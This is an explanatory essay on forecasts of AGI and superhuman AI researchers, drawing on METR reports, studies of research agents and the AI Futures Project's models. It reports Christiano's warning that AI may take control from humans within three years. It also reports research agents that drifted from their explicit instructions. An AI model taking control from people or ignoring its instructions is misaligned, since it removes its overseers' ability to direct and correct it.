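Kinniment and colleagues found that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that none of the AI evaluations the models designed was useful to METR's staff. Progress on ordinary tasks was much faster. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of such tasks was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

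The models' designs have improved, though. Newsroom America reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful. Perhaps the designs were good enough to discuss but not to spend weeks building.

These ratings can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because nobody knows how far apart "clearly below" and "borderline above" are, or how far "borderline above" is from a good researcher's work. The finding that no design was useful is also hard to interpret without knowing how many human proposals METR's staff would reject. Faisal adds that the update included only a few judgment tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

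### Research from question to paper

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents' judgment over whole research projects. They took two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave an agent the central question of each. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

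Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, graphics processors for experiments, and access to the web. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The research was much worse than the engineering. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. They did find a few minor results interesting. For example, one agent found that training a model to imitate only the style of a misbehaving AI did not make it misbehave more broadly.

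The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the table model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". If a quick experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, a researcher who gives up after one negative result will discard 70% of the good ideas. Because the agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, this habit left them with the weakest ones.

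Both agents spent less than half of their budget for the model, so they weren't short of money. They could also get criticism whenever they wanted it. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, rejected every draft over 15 rounds of revision and raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without redesigning the study.

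If models can recognise weak research more reliably than they can avoid producing it, developers could use AI reviews as a reward in RL, and the gap might close quickly. But Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer was a good judge, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold reproduced nearly all the failures, so the choice of model or scaffold probably didn't cause them. But the results describe models from mid-2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

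Some AI-written papers have passed blind peer review, but this is weak evidence against these results. One of three manuscripts by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. However, conference acceptance depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give an 88% chance of at least one.

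### Learning on the job

Current models can't learn on the job because their parameters stay fixed during use, and changing them would be difficult. One copy of the parameters serves many customers, so a lesson from one customer's work would affect the others and might reveal private information. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it. New training can also damage the network's existing knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, so the developer would have to retest the model after each change.

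Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025) that this inability to keep learning was a major obstacle to replacing office workers. He compared the problem to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then sending them away and giving the next student written notes on the mistakes. He thought there was an even chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

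Memory files work much like those notes. An agent that handles invoices can record that one supplier always lists tax on a separate page and use that fact in every later session. It is much harder to write down how an experienced bookkeeper senses that an invoice looks wrong.

A long context window can keep a model's experience in full instead of as a summary, and models learn a good deal from what is in the window. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 this way, and did better when the harness kept a fuller record of play. But the window fills up quickly. In the training set-up described earlier, attempts to fix one software bug averaged 131,000 tokens, so a million-token window would hold about seven such attempts, while a programmer's experience includes thousands of bugs.

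Agents can stray from their instructions even when they can keep written records. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could keep a research log, but they drifted from explicit instructions about how long to explore and how often to get outside reviews. Both of the agents' papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

Researchers are finding ways to update a model's parameters with less forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on older ones. Ordinary training cut its score on the old questions by 89%. When they updated only the small parts of a memory layer that the new facts activated most, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

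*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Shenfeld and colleagues, uses the model as its own teacher. The model answers with a demonstration of the task in view, then learns to answer the same way without it. The model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones. Forgetting old skills therefore looks like a problem that better methods can reduce. Learning in these experiments is still much easier than learning in an ordinary job, where nobody prepares the demonstrations or marks which events are worth remembering.

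Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists Patel among the people who have since revised their forecasts toward shorter timelines, following METR's report on Anthropic. An earlier date is compatible with Patel's original argument if faster AI research solves the learning problem sooner. Companies can also train each new model on what users and agents did with the last one, though this is a slower substitute for learning during use. A system that learned only when a new version was released would be frustrating to work with, but it would improve several times a year.

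Patel also pointed out that AI could gain more than a person from learning on the job. If a thousand copies of a model worked in different offices and combined what they learned, each could gain the experience of a thousand workers. Solving on-the-job learning alone could therefore cause a sudden increase in ability.

### Original ideas

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of sceptics' frequent claim that language models only recombine what people have already written. These problems have no published solutions for a model to copy, and a computer can check a new proof.

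Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with important consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Rodriguez mentions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI also helped settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model.

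How much these results prove depends on who or what has checked them. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is written for the proof checker Lean. The first version had 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic used Claude to shorten it to 76,000. At 30 seconds a line, a person would need about 72 working years to read the long version and four months to read the short one. The shorter proof is no more certain, since Lean can check both, but mathematicians are much more likely to learn something from it.

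Lean can't check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. People have to check that, and confirm that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. The statement is easier to check for a famous conjecture that can be stated briefly than for a new theorem with many new definitions. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but the company warned that those without them could contain errors. The number of correct manuscripts also doesn't show how many contain an idea that other mathematicians will want to use.

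If the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis holds up, it will be hard to argue that models can't contribute to original results. Even if Claude only combined known techniques, most human proofs do the same, and nobody had found this combination in 167 years. Because Claude shares the credit with Alpoge, the result isn't evidence that a model could have done it alone.

The proof also leaves open whether models can choose good questions. People had decided long ago that the Riemann Hypothesis was worth proving, and Claude could use Lean to check whether a step was valid. Someone inventing a new field has neither kind of help. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the paper on personas got its highest rating, 3 out of 4, for originality, although the researchers thought it built mainly on earlier work. The agents started with reasonable ideas but were poor at deciding which ones deserved a proper test.

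### World models and bodies

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026, according to the French magazine Alliancy. He thinks intelligence requires a world model, an internal way of predicting what will happen next, including the results of one's own actions. A person who sees a glass slide off a table knows it will probably break, even though they can't predict where each piece will land. LeCun favours systems that learn to predict such general features of a situation and use them to plan.

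He argues that text contains too little information to learn this from. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes of data through the eyes, while the text used to train a large language model came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child has therefore taken in about 50 times as much.

The amount of data may not matter much, because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. People blind from birth also learn how the world works without any visual data. LeCun answers the point about repetition by arguing that a system needs regularities in the data to learn.

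There is also direct evidence that a network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can learn a world model, at least of a very simple world. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, so the result doesn't show that text is enough to learn how a kitchen works.

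Performance is a better guide than either argument, and it partly supports LeCun. METR's time horizons are far shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Marcus suggests another test, in which a model watches a two-hour film that nobody has seen and discusses the key points of the plot. The model couldn't take its answer from reviews, and it would have to follow the characters' motives as well as the images.

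Even if LeCun is right about language models, AGI may not be far away. Frontier models already learn from images as well as text, and companies can add other kinds of training or combine several systems. If language models lack something needed for AGI, that would delay it only if the missing part takes a long time to build.

### Reliability

Marcus considers reliability the main problem with current AI, and Andrej Karpathy has given a reason to expect it to improve slowly. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led the AI work on Tesla's self-driving cars, told Patel in an October 2025 interview that each additional "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. He said Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

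In the same interview, Karpathy put AGI about a decade away. He said that agents couldn't learn continually, weren't good enough with images and other media, and couldn't use computers properly. He said this before Claude Opus 4.5 was released, and some of these weaknesses have since shrunk. Claude Fable 5.2 fully completes 55% of the tasks on a version of OSWorld, the computer-use test, which shows real ability but is still short of the first nine, or 90% reliability.

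Karpathy had also found that coding agents helped little with the unusual code of a small language model he was writing. In 2026 he released Autoresearch, which Kirgis and colleagues describe as a short loop in which an agent works on a small model's training code and software scores each trial. This is a large change in how he uses agents, though the automatic scoring makes it possible to discard failed trials.

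Marcus thinks that much of the recent progress came from software around the model, such as programs that run code, check results and manage the model's work, rather than from larger models. If he is right, reliability should rise quickly in programming and mathematics but slowly where nobody can build a good check. Employers don't care whether the model or the software prevents a mistake, but forecasters who extended a trend from checked work to unchecked work would predict dates that are too early.

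A newer model can also be worse at something earlier models seemed to have mastered. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a weakness he thought was in the past. Most of the feedback he had seen was negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

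### Which gaps would delay which milestone?

Whether a missing ability stands in the way of AGI depends on the definition. The table compares three of the milestones, assuming the system is otherwise good enough.

| Missing ability | AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Metaculus's "general AI system" | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment without quick feedback | Blocks it | May not block it | Blocks it, unless cheap trial and error can replace judgment |
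| Learning on the job | Blocks it | May not block it | May not block it, if the company retrains its models often |
| Original ideas | Blocks it | May not block it | Blocks it |
| Physical skill | Does not block it | Blocks it | Does not block it |
| High reliability | Blocks it | May not block it | Depends on how cheaply the company can catch mistakes |

A model that is poor at generating original ideas might be an excellent bookkeeper, but it would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's definition because it would not be better than 90% of professional mathematicians or novelists. Metaculus's definition produces almost the opposite pattern because it tests robotics but not long projects. A system that can't store long-term memories can score at most 90% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

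AI can speed up AI research even if none of these gaps closes. Anthropic's pace doubled while models did much of the work, with people supplying the judgment.

A superhuman AI researcher has to work without those people. It might make up for poor judgment by trying many more ideas. Suppose a good scientist picks a successful direction 20% of the time and an agent does so 2% of the time. For a 90% chance of at least one success, the scientist needs 11 attempts and the agent needs 114. Kirgis and colleagues' agents each had a budget of $3,000 for the model. At that price per attempt, 114 attempts would cost $342,000, which a frontier company could easily afford. But experiments on large models cost far more, and something still has to recognise any good results among the 114.

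Some research tasks aim to improve a known score, such as the speed at which a small model trains, and agents have already beaten the human baseline on one of these tasks. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development consists of such work and how much depends on open-ended research. If most of it is work with a known score, agents could automate most of a company's research before they could write a paper that NeurIPS would accept.

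## How do forecasters turn these trends into dates?

To project a date, a forecaster needs to know how much AI can do now, how fast that is growing, and how much the milestone requires. Suppose the milestone is a time horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon has to double about 3.4 times. That takes about 12 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, the rate reported from METR's November update, and about 24 months if it doubles every seven months, the rate in METR's original paper.

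From Naam's estimate of 16 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI, the same target is 9.3 doublings away, which takes 33 or 65 months. But his figure requires success 80% of the time, and the 16-hour figure only 50%. The table separates the effect of the success rate from the effect of the tasks, using METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview and the 50% horizon worked out earlier from OpenAI's success rates:

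| Starting point | Success rate | Doublings to 167 hours | Wait if horizons double every 3.6 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 16 h | 50% | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| METR's tasks, 4 h | 80% | 5.4 | 19 months | 38 months |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 2 h 13 min | 50% | 6.2 | 22 months | 44 months |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 16 min | 80% | 9.3 | 33 months | 65 months |

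Counting the waits on METR's tasks from early 2026 and those on OpenAI's from October gives dates from spring 2027 to spring 2032. Even the 2032 date assumes that reliability on OpenAI's tasks will improve as fast as horizons on METR's. If OpenAI's 80% horizon instead doubles every 19 months, as estimated earlier, the wait would be nearly 15 years, though the doubling-time estimate is fragile.

The required horizon is just as debatable. Raising it from a working month to a working year of 2,000 hours adds 3.6 doublings, or another 13 to 25 months. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, suspects that a much shorter horizon may be enough. Very few jobs are a single year-long task, because companies divide big software projects into pieces that take a person a few weeks. If agents could divide work in the same way, an 80-hour horizon might be enough for projects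 of any size, which is only 2.3 doublings from 16 hours. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project also starts by extrapolating, then adds the effect of AI on research. Its first milestone is the automated coder (AC), an AI that the leading company would keep over its human programmers if it had to choose. The model tracks the growth of effective compute and estimates how much an AC would need. It first based this estimate on METR's time horizons, and in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives, coding uplift and revenue.

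A coding uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't speed up a company's software engineers at all, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 is what grows exponentially. If uplift is now *U* and that quantity doubles every *T* months, the wait for an AC is:

*T* × log₂((*U*_AC − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an AC at 20. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. Changing one of his numbers at a time gives these dates:

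| Assumption changed | Date of an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

The two low values for current uplift come from METR's trial with software developers, which METR thinks understated the benefit. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from surveys at Anthropic, where reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose twelvefold, doubling every two months. But Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, so the forecasters recalculated as if it had arrived on schedule and got 3.5 months. Employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them, but this changes the doubling time only if they exaggerate more than they used to. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect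 for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

For the revenue method, the forecasters use the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They extend that relation and guess how much a company with an AC would earn. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

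In the full model, coding uplift grows faster as AI takes over the last coding tasks, and automated research speeds up the growth of effective compute. Progress beyond an AC depends heavily on "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from the results. The August version also accounted for the time it takes to train a new AI model before a better algorithm brings any benefit, which made the fastest scenarios less likely.

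Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the assumptions for all three. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have subconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their views, though they tried to choose the numbers before looking at the results.

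Each forecaster then adjusted the model's output by judgment. The August update gives these dates for an automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their early dates are only five months apart, but their late dates are 40 years apart. Lifland allowed for a shortage of training data and for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had done the same with an older model, moving its date for a similar milestone from December 2028 to 2030. By August, he thought the later date looked more accurate. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%.

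### How the dates moved

Forecasts have moved both earlier and later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, says that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were still writing. Others on the team expected it later. Alexander suggested reading *AI 2027* as an 80th-percentile fast case, with about a 20% chance that events would move at least that quickly. In November 2025, Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* reported that even Kokotajlo now thought AGI would probably not arrive this decade.

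The forecasts moved slightly earlier again between April and August 2026, and most of the change was in the methods. In August, Kokotajlo saw a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. On 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. Their estimates of the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work (TED-AI) before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

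They had estimated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They used several methods to work out what it meant for an SAR:

| Method | Date of an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
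| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the full model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

A simple model by Tom Davidson also gave 2027, assuming AI can keep speeding up its own progress through better software alone.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's ratings to predict that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of the year. The obvious weakness is that Claude had not yet reached the highest level, full autonomy, in any area. Predicting when it will do so means extending a trend from the lower levels to a level for which there is no data.

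The full model simulates many possible futures under different assumptions. To get the February date, the forecasters kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Even in Kokotajlo's August version, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance, so the futures they kept are among the fastest the model can produce.

If METR's estimate of 1.7 could be wrong, taking it at face value makes the forecast date too early. Suppose METR would arrive at about 1.7 half the time when the speed-up really is that large, and 5% of the time when it is much smaller. Out of 1,000 simulated futures, 40 would be fast, and 20 of those would produce METR's estimate, as would 48 of the 960 slower ones. The fast futures would then make up only 20 of 68, or 29%. However, this calculation relies on the model's original 4%, and the model may be wrong, given how unlikely it made the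 speed-up METR estimated. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the speed-up then grew less steeply between May and November.

The filtered futures also rest on a testable claim. In the typical one, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the August update cites, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research tasks whose results can be checked. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents were poor at deciding which ideas to pursue. They ran on slightly older models, but the bigger difference is that nobody could score their choices automatically. A forecaster who thinks frontier research is mostly checkable work should take the February date more seriously than one who does not.

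### How much rests on one report

Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest single reason they changed their minds. Outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration came from AI because of Anthropic's redactions. In the lowest case worked out earlier, AI's contribution would be 1.15 instead of 1.7, and the forecasters would have had little reason to revise their dates.

The extrapolations from staff surveys and automation ratings don't rely on METR's estimate, and they still give dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. Rejecting METR's judgment while trusting Anthropic's own figures would therefore move the date by only months. A reader who trusts neither is left with roughly the August forecasts. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace within weeks, which may give outsiders more to examine.

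Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have updated their forecasts sooner, since METR mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying, and that some have now shifted them too far. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised "but not shocked" if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

### What other forecasters expect

Paul Christiano helped invent RL from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, which he described as systems much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if development doesn't slow. He had changed his mind because of how well AI now does research in computer science and mathematics, and because of METR's findings at Anthropic.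 His forecast therefore shares much of its evidence with the AI Futures Project's.

The lectures add an argument from mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than people had made in the previous decade, and that machine learning could see similar progress. He granted that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, but companies are also investing far more in automating it. The comparison is weakest on messiness, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while a new training method may need weeks of experiments before anyone knows whether it works.

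In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano also warns of a high risk that AI will take control from humans within three years. This forecast covers what AI systems would do as well as what they could do, so it isn't a date for AGI. He said there is no quantitative model behind the risk and that any number is someone's subjective opinion.

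Surveys and forecasting sites give much later dates. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other questions, was 2047. The survey counts AGI as having arrived when most of the panel agrees that it exists. Both dates assume this happens before 2100, and the median forecast for that was 80%. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of that 80%.

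In late July, the Metaculus community forecast "weakly general" AI for August 2028 and the first "general AI system" for October 2032. Forecasters have to allow for regulation, pauses and wars, because neither question is conditional on development going as fast as it can.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, assuming science continued without major disruption. The survey is older than any of the agents described here, so it is mainly useful for showing how the wording of a question affects the answer.

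| Forecast | When made | Milestone | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Development does not slow | About a third within a year |
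| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First "general AI system", including robotics | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2047 |

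### Facts and definitions

Forecast dates differ partly because the questions differ. AI Impacts asked some of the researchers it surveyed about occupations instead of tasks, and their answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. Yet a machine that can do every task in an occupation can presumably do the occupation. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, largely because the later one requires robotics and harder tests.

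A definition can also concern either what AI could do or what employers actually use it for. One forecast discussed on Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It treats AI doing half of those jobs as a separate event, which could come up to ten years later even in its central scenario. An office worker asking about her job and an investor asking about the technology could therefore need different dates from the same forecast.

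Forecasts also differ in the conditions they assume, so two people who agree on every technical question can still publish different numbers. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had not agreed on whether their dates allowed for government intervention. Lifland and colleagues then agreed to give dates that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose an SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 under that assumption, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown large enough to prevent it. The chance that one actually arrives in 2027 is then 0.7 × 60%, or 42%.

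However, definitions and conditions can't explain the gap between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. TED-AI has to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, which is in most respects a higher standard than the institute's 90th percentile, yet the project expects it decades sooner. A slowdown would have to last for most of those decades to make the forecasts agree. The institute's experts answered before METR's report and GPT-6 Astra came out, so some of them may have changed their minds since.

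The remaining disagreement is about facts, especially whether automated AI research would quickly produce broad ability. The AI Futures Project expects that an SAR would soon build systems that can do everyone else's work. Someone who thinks those systems would first need years of experience in hospitals, courts and sales departments could expect an SAR in 2027 and still put AGI in the 2040s. Patel has long stressed how hard it is for AI to learn on the job, but he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026).

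### How well have past forecasts done?

Confident predictions of human-level AI have a poor history. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. He and Allen Newell had earlier predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took about 40. Simon had no measured trend he could have used to see after two years that he was wrong. Current forecasters also publish shorter-term predictions that others can check before the main date arrives.

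*AI 2027* is the most thoroughly graded forecast. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that the world was moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario correctly predicted that early 2026 would be a period of coding automation, and it was roughly right about how far Chinese models would lag. It wrongly predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, and it overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

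An earlier grading had put the pace at about 65%, but part of the improvement came from the forecasters dropping some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the August evaluation. The individual results behind the average also differ widely. A comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts quotes the newsletter's criticism that AI was speeding up software research by only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted by then, and that benchmarks and data-centre construction had raised the overall figure. An author of *AI 2027* replied that company revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction.

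By November, the same forecasters said that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change may be real, since models improved a great deal in between. But the forecasters had also revised their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, which shows how uncertain this measure is. The prediction about research pace matters more for the dates than any other in the scenario, and it is also the hardest to grade.

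Cotra's best-known forecast, from 2020, estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford it. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review by Alexander, who found that the forecast was close on spending and the price of computing power. But it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, a 30% annual gain multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while a 200% gain multiplies it by 243. The low figure, which came mainly from one paper on image recognition, made the forecast far too slow.

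In January 2026 Cotra made a much narrower forecast, of the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Starting from about five hours, the answer depended on which period she took the growth rate from:

| Doubling time | Period it came from | Predicted horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 16 hours |
| 118 days | Since 2024 | 43 hours |
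| 3.5 months | 2025 | 54 hours |

Her January median was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she should have based her forecast on the most recent year instead of the previous seven. She then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. METR's original tasks can't show whether it did, but the reports from its November update put the best public models at about a working week, so her January median was too low and her revised guess may have been too high.

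In the same January forecast, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. She defined this as the point where firing every researcher and engineer would slow progress by only 25%. No company is known to have come close. This is consistent with her forecast, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen, but it doesn't support the shorter dates.

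Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up in 2026 was also low if METR is right. In the spring, when Anthropic's staff were reporting fourfold productivity gains, he guessed in a post for Redwood Research that AI made the company's researchers about 1.55 times as fast. That guess is consistent with his forecast. If experiments take half of a project's time, as in the earlier feedback example, making researchers 1.55 times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of 1.22. Researchers would have to be 5.7 times as fast to make the whole project go 1.7 times as fast, so METR's estimate, if correct, implies a much larger change in their work than Greenblatt thought AI was making in the spring.

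Others have also underestimated AI. Christiano says his clearest error over the years was expecting slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating AI. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI at its games.

Predictions about what AI would do in practice have more often been too fast. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Amodei later said this had happened at Anthropic but not overall. Mowshowitz still counts the prediction as wrong. Revenue is an exception, having exceeded even the forecast in *AI 2027*. AGI forecasts depend on predictions about both benchmarks and practical use, so correcting for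 past errors on benchmarks would move the date earlier, while correcting for past errors about practical use would move it later.

The 2027 forecasts will be testable soon, though one year can't settle much. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz warns against treating everyone who saw a real chance of upheaval in 2027 as discredited if none occurs. How much credibility they lose should depend on the odds they gave. Suppose one forecaster gives an SAR in 2027 a 60% chance and a sceptic gives it 5%. If none arrives and nobody has slowed development, the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of 2.4, because the sceptic gave that result a 95% chance and the other forecaster gave it 40%. If one does arrive, the evidence favours the other forecaster by a factor of 12.
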